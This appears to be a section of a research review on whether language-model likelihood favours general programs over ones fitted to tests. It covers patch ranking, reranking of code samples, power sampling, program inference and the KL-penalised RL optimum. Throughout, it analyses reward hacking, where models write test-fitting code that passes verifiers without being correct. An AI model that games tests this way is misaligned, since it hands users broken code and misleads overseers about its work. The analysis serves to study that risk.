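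The evidence that likelihood saves time is fairly consistent. Kang and Yoo, in *Language Models Can Prioritize Patches for Practical Program Patching*, applied it to five repair tools. For up to 70% of bugs, it reduced the number of patches someone must inspect before finding a correct one. It cut the total number inspected by up to two-thirds. Yang and colleagues had TBar generate up to 100 patches for each bug and looked at the 72 that passed the tests. Ranking by entropy-delta moved 60 of them up the list and 12 down. The average gain was 24 places, but the median was only 5, so a minority of bugs account for most of the improvement. Kolak et al. (2022), in *Patch Generation with Language Models*, compared models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger ones ranked patches better.

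Choosing among patches that have already passed is harder. Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022), in *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, had nine models write their own patches, typically 200 per bug. Some models rewrote the whole faulty function, some filled a gap in it, and some wrote a single line. The researchers ran the tests, inspected every plausible patch by hand, and recorded the average entropy per token for each group. The table gives some of their results for Defects4J and QuixBugs, a set of small faulty algorithms.

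| Model and task | Defects4J: correct / plausible / failing | QuixBugs (Python): correct / plausible / failing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, whole function | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.16 |
| InCoder 6.7B, filling a gap | 0.45 / 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 / 0.65 |
| GPT-NeoX, single line | 0.39 / 0.42 / 0.71 | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.55 |
| Codex, single line | 0.19 / 0.28 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.23 / 0.60 |

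Failing patches had the highest entropy in every row of the full results. The gap between correct and plausible patches was much smaller. Correct patches had lower entropy than plausible ones in 26 of the 32 comparisons, tied with them in 3, and had higher entropy in 3. By the paper's definitions, the plausible group should include the correct patches. If it does, the gap between correct and overfitted patches is somewhat wider than the table shows.

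For a ten-token line written by Codex, and assuming natural logarithms, the Defects4J averages in the last row would make a typical plausible patch about 18 times as probable as a failing one, but a correct patch only about 2.5 times as probable as a plausible one. Likelihood is therefore most useful for separating passing patches from failing ones, which the tests already do. Among programs that pass, where only a prior can guide the choice, it is weak evidence of correctness.

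Xia and colleagues also found that ranking by total entropy worked slightly better than ranking by average entropy, possibly because the total favours short patches.

Yang and colleagues reported a much stronger result. Each of the 197 bugs in their ranking test had one correct patch and at least one overfitted patch. Entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs, or 64%. Shibboleth, which compares each patch with the original code and checks which code the passing tests exercise, did so for 85, or 43%. Picking at random would succeed for about 30 bugs if every bug had the same number of patches, and for somewhat more if the numbers vary.

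In a second test, they classified 2,147 plausible patches as correct if entropy-delta was positive and as overfitted if it was negative. This method recognised 76% of the correct patches and 62% of the overfitted ones. Panther, a classifier trained on labelled patches, recognised the same share of correct patches but more of the overfitted ones, 70%.

The paper nevertheless reports higher precision for entropy-delta, 0.90 against Panther's 0.76, where precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. Precision depends on the share of patches that were correct before filtering. The published figures imply that this share was about 82% for entropy-delta but only about 56% for Panther. The two scores therefore cannot come from the same set of patches, and the difference in precision is not good evidence that likelihood is the better filter.

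### Why the two repair studies differ

Xia and colleagues found a small difference in entropy between correct and plausible patches, while entropy-delta ranked the correct patch first for almost two-thirds of bugs. The results may differ because the patches came from different sources. In the first study, language models wrote all the patches, so even the overfitted ones were reasonably likely under a language model. In the second, the overfitted patches came from seven repair tools, some of which produce code that no programmer would write. The description of the data also suggests that the correct patch was usually the developer's own fix. If so, a model could rank it first because it resembles human code, even if likelihood doesn't indicate whether the other patches are wrong.

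The first study is the closer comparison for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained writes all the candidates. If it writes a test-fitting program, it has sampled that program from the same likelihoods that are supposed to exclude it.

The model may also have seen the developer's fix during pretraining. The projects in Defects4J are public, and the benchmark first appeared in 2014. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the charting bug, it repaired the bug and named the commit that contained the developer's fix. They argue that their classification test is less exposed to this problem because its patches date from 2023, after their models' training data ended. But tools generated those patches for old bugs, and the developers' fixes for the same bugs are older. If the training data contains the correct patch but not the overfitted ones, the comparison favours the correct patch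 even more.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured how familiar bug benchmarks are to models. They compared models' scores on the files that contain the fixes with their scores on files from repositories created in 2024. The oldest model, codegen-multi, gave the Defects4J files an average negative log-probability of 0.15, which was 5.6 times lower than for the new Java code. It predicted all five of the next tokens correctly 82% of the time, 34 percentage points more often than for new repositories. In one case it reproduced the rest of a solution word for word, including the comments.

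Newer models showed weaker signs of memorisation. Codegen-multi's score on GitBug-Java, a 2023 benchmark designed to avoid leakage, was 3.8 times its score on Defects4J. For Llama 3.1 70B the ratio was 1.27. Ramos and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to Llama's much larger training set, and note that the new repositories may also differ from older code in style. They scored whole files, where most lines are unrelated to the bug, so the study shows that memorisation could inflate patch rankings but not by how much.

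Xia and colleagues considered QuixBugs unlikely to be in the training data, so their results allow a rough check for memorisation. Averaged over all 16 combinations of model and task, plausible patches had about 0.04 more entropy per token than correct ones on Defects4J, but only about 0.02 more on QuixBugs. The gap between plausible and failing patches was about 0.12 on both. Memorised fixes could explain this pattern by widening the gap between plausible and correct patches on Defects4J. The pattern could also appear if most plausible patches for the small QuixBugs programs were correct, since the two groups would then contain nearly the same patches.

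Xia and colleagues also checked whether the patches were memorised. Of 354 successful repairs on Defects4J, 66% included a correct patch that differed from the developer's. For the models with public training data, they found the developer's fix in that data for 20 of 128 repairs. Most of the repairs were therefore not copies, but familiarity could still have affected the rankings.

A decisive test would rank plausible patches for bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data ended, and the same model would write both the correct and the overfitted patches. Neither of these studies ran such a test. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) rewrote the code in repair benchmarks without changing its meaning. Neural repair tools then produced significantly fewer plausible and correct patches, which suggests that part of their success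 depends on the code's familiar wording.

Instead of using a patch's likelihood, *PatchZero* (2023) gives a pretrained model labelled examples of similar patches and asks it whether a new one is correct. It reached 82.7% accuracy on patches from repair tools for which it had no labelled examples. A model may therefore hold information about correctness that a patch's likelihood does not reveal.

### Bugs that are more probable than their fixes

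Programmers make some mistakes so often that the buggy code is itself probable under a language model. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied 16,899 pairs of a buggy Java statement and its fix. The pairs came from a collection of "simple, stupid bugs", each fixable by changing one statement. They cite Jesse and colleagues' earlier finding that a language model was almost twice as likely to write the buggy version as the correct one.

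One explanation is that the model has seen the bug more often than the fix. A bug enters a project before its fix does, and copies of the project may keep the bug long after it is fixed in the original. Al-Kaswan and colleagues checked whether each version appeared in the Stack v2, the public code collection their models were trained on. They found neither version in 67% of pairs. Where they found only one, it was more often the fix.

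The models still wrote the buggy lines far more often than the fixes. They did so most when the training data contained the bug, and having the fix in the training data helped only slightly. Exposure to the bug therefore makes the problem worse but does not fully explain it. A programmer wrote each of these bugs in that place, so the code before it may lead a model to the same mistake.

The same models preferred the fixes by some measures of likelihood. Comparing each version's least probable token favoured the fix whichever version the model had seen, and so did comparing the most probable token. But the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the probabilities are spread over the tokens, favoured the bug when the model had seen only the bug.

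A model can write a bug more often than its fix even when the fix scores higher on these measures, because how often a model writes a line depends on the product of all the line's token probabilities. Suppose the bug's three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and the fix's have 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The fix has the higher minimum and the higher maximum, but the products are 0.192 for the bug and 0.144 for the fix, so the model would write the bug a third more often.

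## Can likelihood pick the intended program among those that pass the examples?

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a task. Six fail the examples in the prompt, two pass but are wrong on other inputs, and two are correct. A random choice is right 20% of the time. If likelihood ranked the six failing programs last but ordered the other four at random, its top choice would be right 50% of the time. Running the examples and picking at random from the programs that pass would give the same 50%. As with patches, only a ranking of the four programs that pass can show whether the model's prior favours the correct ones.

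Most studies of *reranking*, or choosing one answer from many samples, rank all the samples, passing and failing alike.

### Ranking before and after the tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5%. The last figure is the maximum possible for those samples, because the same tests were used for grading. Choosing by mean log-probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement over a single sample. Ranking by total log-probability could be slightly worse than choosing at random.

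Likelihood did not help a much weaker model, GPT-Neo 125M. In *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022), choosing the model's most probable program lowered the share of problems solved from 1.4% to 1.0%, although more of the chosen programs ran. A separate model trained to rank programs raised the share to 6.5%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often programs that pass the examples are correct. They used APPS, a benchmark of coding problems whose descriptions include three examples. On the introductory problems, a random sample from Codex was correct 4.1% of the time. When they drew 1,000 samples per problem and kept those that passed the three examples, a random survivor was correct 22.8% of the time. At least one of the 1,000 samples was correct for 25.0% of the problems, so even a prior that picked a correct survivor whenever there was one would have added only about two percentage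 points.

Later methods added other signals to likelihood. According to *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), Coder-Reviewer, by Zhang and colleagues, averages the mean log-probability of the code given the task description and that of the description given the code. The second term could plausibly penalize test-fitting programs, since the words "return the square" are harder to predict from three branches for the inputs 2, 3 and 5 than from `n * n`.

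Other methods look for agreement between samples. *MBR-Exec*, the method in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, runs all the candidates on the same inputs and picks the one whose outputs match those of the most other candidates. *CodeT* (2022) has the model write tests as well as programs. It groups programs that pass the same tests and prefers large groups that pass many tests, according to *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). Agreement can help even without running the code. In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023), a score based on how much the samples' texts have in common ranked one Codex model's HumanEval programs slightly better than mean log-probability did.

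*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with and without a filter that discards programs failing a few trial tests. CodeLlama-7B generated 50 programs per problem, and the researchers graded the program each method chose on a fuller set of tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with likelihood normalised for length.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP-S+ | LiveCodeBench |
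|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2 | 41.9 | 13.3 |
| Likelihood | 38.7 | 42.6 | 16.3 |
| Coder-Reviewer | 40.5 | 43.1 | 15.9 |
| Agreement of outputs | 49.5 | 57.8 | 23.7 |
| Filter only | 59.7 | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| Filter, then likelihood | 60.4 | 59.7 | 32.5 |
| Filter, then Coder-Reviewer | 61.3 | 60.2 | 32.2 |
| Filter, then agreement of outputs | 70.1 | 69.3 | 38.7 |
| Best possible choice | 76.2 | 72.0 | 44.1 |

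On HumanEval+, choosing by likelihood beat a random choice by 8.5 points among all samples, but by only 0.7 points among samples that had passed the trial tests. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from avoiding programs that the trial tests would have rejected. Among samples that passed, choosing by likelihood was slightly worse than choosing at random on MBPP-S+, but 2.9 points better on the harder LiveCodeBench problems, a fifth of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one.

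Agreement of outputs closed between 63% and 76% of that distance. However, this method had an advantage over likelihood because Li and colleagues let it compare programs on the inputs of the grading tests, though without the expected outputs.

Likelihood is still used to rerank code. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) lists it as one of four main approaches, along with matching code to the task description, running tests, and asking a language model to judge. Some of the best recent results for likelihood come from decompilation, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) generated 100 candidates per function and scored the ones that compiled. In three of four settings, likelihood was the best method that did not run the code. In those three, it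 beat a random choice by 5.1 to 8.0 points and closed 21% to 35% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. In the fourth, it scored 70.4%, against 69.5% for a random choice and 86.3% for a method that ran the candidates.

*Decaf* (2026) also reports one decompilation test in which length-adjusted log-probability beat a method that used feedback from a compiler and a neural network. This result provides little evidence about test-fitting, because the compiled program in the prompt determines what the function does on every input, whereas a few examples leave most of its behaviour unspecified.

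### Sampling from a sharpened model

Another way to use likelihood is to change how the model samples. The *power distribution* raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / (sum of p(z)^α over all answers z)

With α = 1 this is the original model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

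Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a low *temperature*, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations. The other 40% of the time, it starts with B and always continues the same way. Each of the six A answers has probability 0.1, and the B answer has probability 0.4. With α = 4, the power distribution gives the B answer about 98% of the time. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent chooses A 84% of the time, because it picks the first token using only the probabilities of A and B. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes the power distribution as favouring tokens that lead to a few very probable continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones.

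In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled approximately from this distribution without training the model further or checking its answers. On reasoning tasks, a single answer was about as good as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm, and sometimes better. They conclude that a base model's most probable answers are closely related to good reasoning. Their sampler was slow, but *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a method with less than a tenth of the delay.

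In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) questioned why this works. They trained a model to match the power distribution, and it came much closer than existing samplers do. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They concluded that the benefit comes from finding answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, and that matching the power distribution exactly matters little.

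These results support a link between likelihood and correctness across all samples. They don't show whether likelihood can pick the intended program among those that pass, because the method uses no tests. Sharpening with α = 4 would turn a ratio of 200 to 1 into 1.6 billion to 1. This would strengthen any preference the model already has for general code, but it would equally strengthen a preference for a wrong program.

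Sharpening can reverse a preference because it acts on texts, not on functions. In the earlier example, 20 squaring texts with a probability of 0.001 each were together more probable than one test-fitting text with a probability of 0.004. With α = 4, the test-fitting text becomes about 13 times as probable as all 20 squaring texts combined.

### A language model as a prior over Python programs

Chan and Cotterell tested the prior more directly. In their setting, a user has a function in mind and gives one or more examples. A method then chooses further inputs, and the user supplies the correct output for each. The aim is to identify the function with as few questions as possible.

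*Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) points out that adding a function always makes a program less probable under the grammar-based prior of DreamCoder, an earlier system. Chan and Cotterell's language-model prior can give a long but predictable program a high probability.

The method samples 64 programs from the model, using a prompt that contains the examples, and discards those that get an example wrong. The remaining programs start with equal weight. The prior already influences how often each program appears, so also weighting them by likelihood would count the prior twice.

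When too few programs remain, the method samples new ones with a prompt that also includes the answers collected so far. The longer prompt changes the programs' probabilities, so each program that fits all the answers receives a correcting weight:

w = p₀(f) / q(f)

Here p₀ is the program's probability under the original prompt and q is its probability under the new one. If two programs both have q = 0.01, but one has p₀ = 0.001 and the other 0.004, their weights are 0.1 and 0.4. The weights restore the preferences the model had before the prompt included the new answers.

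Next, the method runs the programs on 64 more inputs generated by a language model and groups programs that give the same output on every input. A group's total weight estimates the probability of that behaviour. If one group has more than half the weight, the method returns a program from it. Otherwise, it asks the user about one of the 64 inputs.

The method picks the input whose answer has the highest expected information. Suppose the user gives only the example `f(2) = 4`, and three groups of programs remain: `n * n` with weight 0.40, `n + n` with 0.35, and `2 ** n` with 0.25. The input 4 would not separate `n * n` from `2 ** n`, since both return 16. The input 3 would separate all three, since they return 9, 6 and 8. The expected information is 1.56 bits for the input 3 and 0.93 bits for the input 4, so the method picks 3.

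The prior also appears in a bound on the error of the returned program. Draw N inputs at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f that agrees with the target on all N of them satisfies:

error rate of f ≤ (ln(1/p₀(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

The proof starts from the fact that a program with error rate e agrees with the target on all N random inputs with probability (1 − e)^N, which is at most exp(−Ne). Chan and Cotterell then allow each program f a chance of δ × p₀(f) of breaking its bound. These chances add up to at most δ because the prior probabilities p₀(f) add up to at most 1.

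With N = 64 and δ = 0.05, a program with a negative log-probability of 12 nats has an error rate of at most 23%, and for one with 18 nats the limit is 33%. The less probable program is not necessarily worse, but it needs more examples for the same guarantee. The bound would hold for any prior fixed before the inputs are drawn, even one that favoured lists of special cases.

The guarantee also requires the method to return the right group. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact probabilities, the method returns a wrong group only if that group had more prior weight than the target's group and matched the right answer to every question asked.

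### How often the favoured program is the right one

Chan and Cotterell used *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions that a model must work out from examples. The best of the 18 models in the original study, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7%. Chan and Cotterell ran six smaller models with one or ten initial examples and at most 30 in total. They hid the functions' names to avoid revealing the answers.

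They compared their method with the benchmark's own agent, a language model that decides which inputs to ask about and when to stop. The agent could submit two programs for checking before its final answer, while their method submitted only one. As a control, they returned a program from the largest group in the initial sample without asking any questions. The table gives the percentage of functions each approach got right.

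| Model | Agent, 1 example | Largest group, no questions, 1 example | Full method, 1 example | Agent, 10 examples | Full method, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.8 | 16.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 25.0 | 21.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4 | 15.9 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
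| Ministral 8B | 23.9 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The control comes closest to a pure test of the prior, because it is given one example and returns the behaviour to which the model assigns the highest probability. It was right for 14% to 22% of the functions and beat the agent for four of the six models, although the difference for the smallest model is within the margin of error. Asking questions raised accuracy by another 2 to 12 percentage points. Taking 112 samples instead of asking questions left accuracy at 15% to 22%, significantly below the full method for five of the six models.

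Ministral was the exception, as the agent beat the full method with both one and ten examples. Ministral's largest group was right less often than any other model's, and in 40% of its runs no sampled program fitted all the answers. A prior cannot pick the correct program if the model never writes it. The choice of prompt and temperature also affected Ministral more than any other model.

### Too confident too early

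If a model's probabilities were *calibrated*, groups with 80% of the prior weight would be the target 80% of the time. Chan and Cotterell checked the largest group in each run and found that, for every model, it was the target far less often than its weight implied.

The method stops when it gives one group of programs a probability above 50%. If these probabilities were calibrated, more than half of the runs that stopped this way should have found the right group. For runs with one initial example, the published breakdown of failures implies that only 28% to 48% of those that stopped this way returned a correct program. For Olmo, 63% of all runs settled on a wrong program, 24% settled on a correct one, and in 13% no program fitted the answers. Runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the initial one.

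Part of this gap comes from the grading, which used a tool to search for any input on which the returned program and the target differ. The tool could find such an input outside the 64 used to group programs. When Chan and Cotterell used more inputs for grouping, the method found the target's group less often, but when it did, the returned program was more often correct.

Chan and Cotterell also caution that the benchmark's targets may not be the functions people would consider plausible. In one case from the CodeARC paper, a model wrote a program that fitted all the examples but failed because the hidden function raised an error for a certain kind of list element and the program did not. Someone who saw only the examples might reasonably have expected the model's version.

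Instruction tuning and prompting also altered the prior in this study. All six models were instruction-tuned, and some prompts told them to avoid the most obvious answer or to vary their guesses. The results therefore show that these prompted models were overconfident, but they do not show how well a base model's likelihoods would do.

Chan and Cotterell describe the wrong programs as plausible alternatives that the few questions asked did not rule out. They do not count how many of these programs were fitted to their tests, but there may have been few, because many general rules are consistent with a single example.

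### Priors that match people

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) avoids the problem of arbitrary targets by comparing a language model's prior with human judgments. In the Number Game, people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers between 1 and 100 also follow it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are almost certain that the rule is "powers of two".

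Ellis had one model propose rules in English, used a small pretrained code model, CodeGen 350M, to give each rule a prior probability, and then reweighted the rules using the examples. Apart from a small allowance for noise, a rule that covers k numbers gives each example it covers a probability of 1/k, so narrower rules gain weight. The even numbers cover 50 of the numbers up to 100, and the powers of two cover 7. Four examples that fit both rules raise the weight of the powers of two relative to the even numbers by a factor of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600.

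The same arithmetic favours memorising the examples. The rule "16, 8, 2 or 64" covers only four numbers, so the examples favour it over the powers of two by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1. Only the prior can reverse this preference. Program tests don't favour a narrower program in this way, because someone chooses the inputs and the program only has to give the right outputs.

The pretrained prior matched people's judgments fairly well, and a prior trained on human judgments matched them very closely. The match was significantly worse when Ellis expressed the rules as Python programs instead of English, even after training the prior. In a second experiment, with 112 logical rules about coloured shapes, the trained prior explained 81% of the variation in people's answers. Training mattered more here, and Ellis found the pretrained model highly sensitive to how a rule was worded. CodeGen 350M is very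 small by current standards, so a newer model might do better, but the Python result suggests that a prior over program texts can be a poor match for people's expectations about rules.

Li and Ellis (2024) show in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* that a model can do well without ranking the programs that pass. They trained DeepSeekCoder models on synthetic problems similar to the test problems, sampled many programs for each problem, and returned a random one that fitted the examples. On text-editing tasks, their 33-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct program for 88% of problems, and the random choice was correct for 82%, so ranking could have added at most six percentage points. FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that learns edits from examples, scored 33%.

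Most programs that fitted the examples were correct in Li and Ellis's results, whereas the models in Chan and Cotterell's results often settled on a wrong program. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and Ellis trained their model for the kind of problem it faced, so its samples already reflected a suitable prior. When they trained a smaller model on simpler text-editing problems and tested it on harder ones, its accuracy was 59%, compared with 76% when the training problems came from the harder set.

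Li and Ellis also asked which measure best predicts how many samples the model needs to solve a problem. A program's length and its probability before the model saw the examples were both poor predictors. Its probability after the model had read the examples was a better predictor, though not a perfect one. The trained model was therefore using the examples to decide what to write, rather than just guessing common programs until one fitted.

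One of their programs is a list of answers, yet it generalises. Given examples that turn abbreviations such as NY into US state names, the model wrote a dictionary that included Alabama, which was not in the examples.

### When more evidence is available

In Chan and Cotterell's experiment, adding examples improved accuracy more than using likelihood weights did. Going from one initial example to ten raised the full method's accuracy by 1 to 9 points, depending on the model, while replacing the likelihood weights with equal weights made no significant difference. With likelihood weights, the method did need 1.0 to 2.5 fewer examples on average. Even with equal weights, the model's likelihoods still determined which programs it sampled and how often, so the experiment does not show that the prior was irrelevant.

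Likelihood also added little to selection by output agreement. When Li and colleagues combined likelihood with filtering and agreement, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on HumanEval+ but fell by 0.1 on MBPP-S+ and by 5.3 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that neither likelihood nor Coder-Reviewer helps substantially once enough direct execution is available.

But agreement also uses the prior, because the share of samples that behave alike estimates the probability the model assigns to the function they compute. The strong results for agreement therefore suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to functions are more useful than those it assigns to program texts.

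For the same reason, choosing by agreement fails when the model's most common behaviour is wrong. Suppose 50 programs pass the visible tests. Of these, 30 branch on the tested inputs and return nothing for any other input, while the other 20 compute squares. On new inputs, the 30 test-fitting programs agree with one another and outnumber the 20 correct ones, so the method picks one of the 30.

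## What does a penalty for leaving the reference model preserve in theory?

Reranking and filtering choose among a model's samples without changing its probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities, and the KL penalty keeps the new ones closer to the reference model's. For any reward and any positive penalty weight β, one can calculate exactly which distribution over answers maximizes expected reward minus the penalty, and therefore what the penalty would preserve if training reached that maximum.

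### The best distribution under the penalty

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, π(y) for the trained model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. For a single prompt, the objective is:

J(π) = sum of π(y) r(y) − β × sum of π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Adding a little probability to an answer y changes the objective, per unit of probability, by

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β

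At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer where it is low to one where it is high would improve the score. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that nothing scores better by rewriting the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

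In the earlier squaring example, the reference model gave 2% to the general `square`, 0.01% to the version with three branches, and 2.2% to all passing programs together. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the formula gives:

| | General `square` | Three branches | All passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.01% | 2.2% |
| β = 1 | 5.2% | 0.026% | 5.8% |
| β = 0.1 | 90.7% | 0.45% | 99.8% |
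| β approaching 0 | 90.9% | 0.45% | 100% |

The general program is 200 times as probable as the test-fitting one in every row.

### Programs with equal rewards keep their odds

For any two programs f and g, the optimum gives

π*(f) / π*(g) = π₀(f) / π₀(g) × exp((r(f) − r(g)) / β)

If both programs pass and earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so their odds are the same as under the reference model for every β above zero. A weaker penalty moves probability from failing programs to passing ones, but it does not by itself reorder the programs that pass.

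The same cancellation applies to groups of answers. The *accepted set* contains all the answers to a prompt that the verifier accepts, right or wrong, and the *hack share* is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong for the intended task. The optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same number, so the hack share for a given prompt is the same as in the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) checked this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that does single-digit multiplication and a verifier that also accepts certain wrong products. For values of β from 0.05 to 2, the average hack share at the optimum matched the reference model's to within a hundred-millionth.

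The formula predates its use with language models, and Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control from the 2000s. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the interpretation most relevant to the hypothesis, in which the reference model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. They also consider absolute rules, such as that a chatbot must never swear. The ideal distribution then gives zero probability to every text that contains a swear word and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

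Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply this idea to RLVR. Their ideal model is the base model with all rejected answers removed and the relative probabilities of the accepted ones unchanged. They prove that the RLVR optimum converges to this model as β approaches zero. The filtered model is also the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for programs that pass the tests, which is why the last row of the table matches the 91% and 0.5% calculated earlier. Kruszewski and colleagues worked with Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, so their accepted answers were correct. But a filter that uses only three tests for a squaring function also accepts programs fitted to those tests.

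Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that, in general, we can condition a model on an observation, such as a camera image of a diamond in a vault, but not on the fact that the diamond is there. Similarly, we can condition on a program passing its tests, but not on its being correct. Conditioning on a pass therefore produces correct programs only as often as they occur among the reference model's passing programs.

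*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) argues that this reliance on the prior can be an advantage. Developers can never be sure they have the right reward, and human text carries a lot of information about what people want, so staying close to it could keep a model from earning its reward in ways no human would think of. The hypothesis about general code depends on the same hope. Korbak distinguishes the mathematical result, which concerns the optimum, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave like conditioned versions of the reference model.

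Researchers who want varied answers see the same property as a defect. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak or all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum tends to concentrate on few answers. If the reference model makes one correct answer 200 times as probable as another, so does the optimum. The hypothesis depends on this property when the less probable answer is a chain of branches.

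The result also depends on the verifier making the same mistake every time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that, with a noisy verifier, any positive β keeps the total probability of wrong answers below 1, although it can come arbitrarily close to 1 as β shrinks. If a verifier randomly accepted correct answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, their average rewards would differ by 0.7. At β = 0.1, this would multiply the odds in favour of the correct answers by e⁷, or about 1,100. A test suite normally returns the same verdict on a given program at every run, so a test-fitting program always gets the full reward and the general program gains no such advantage.

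### Hard tasks, where most passing programs are test-fitting

Preserving the odds among passing programs helps only if those odds favour general code. Suppose that on a hard task the general program, in all its versions, has a probability of 1 in 10 million under the reference model, while test-fitting programs together have 1 in 10,000, and nothing else passes. The reference model passes about once in 10,000 attempts. If A is that pass rate, Dymetman's formula for the pass rate at the optimum is:

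pass rate = A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

| | Pass rate | Probability of the general program | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 99.9% |
| β = 1 | 0.027% | 0.00003% | 99.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 69% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| β = 0.04 | over 99.99% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 takes the model from almost never passing the tests to passing most of the time, and at both values 999 of every 1,000 passing programs are test-fitting. The general program becomes thousands of times more probable, but no value of β can raise its probability above 1 in 1,001. The strong penalty at β = 1 keeps test-fitting programs rare only because the model rarely solves the task at all.

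On such a task, the penalty is even larger for the general program than for test-fitting programs. A model that always wrote the general program would have a divergence of 16.1 nats from the reference model, because −log(1/10,000,000) is 16.1. A model that always wrote test-fitting programs, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of only 9.2 nats. At β = 0.1, the first model scores −0.61 after the penalty and the second scores 0.08. The untrained reference model scores about 0.0001, so it ranks above the first model even though it almost always fails and the first model is always right.

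The value of β at which the optimum goes from mostly failing a task to mostly passing it depends on how often the reference model passes that task. The optimum passes half the time at β = 0.26 for the squaring task and 0.11 for the hard one. Dymetman gives a similar calculation for a target pass rate of 90%, which requires a β of 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. As a developer weakens the penalty, the tasks that the reference model rarely passes are therefore the last ones the optimum starts to pass. If those are also the tasks where lists of answers are easier to write than the real algorithm, most of the late gains in measured performance will be test-fitting.

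### When the answer includes reasoning

Korbak and colleagues define the optimum over whole sequences of tokens. For a model that reasons before it writes code, the prior therefore covers the reasoning and the code together, and the optimum preserves the odds between complete answers. If the reward depends only on the code, the optimum also preserves the odds between two passing programs when each program's probability is averaged over all possible reasoning. Those odds were 30 to 1 in the earlier example.

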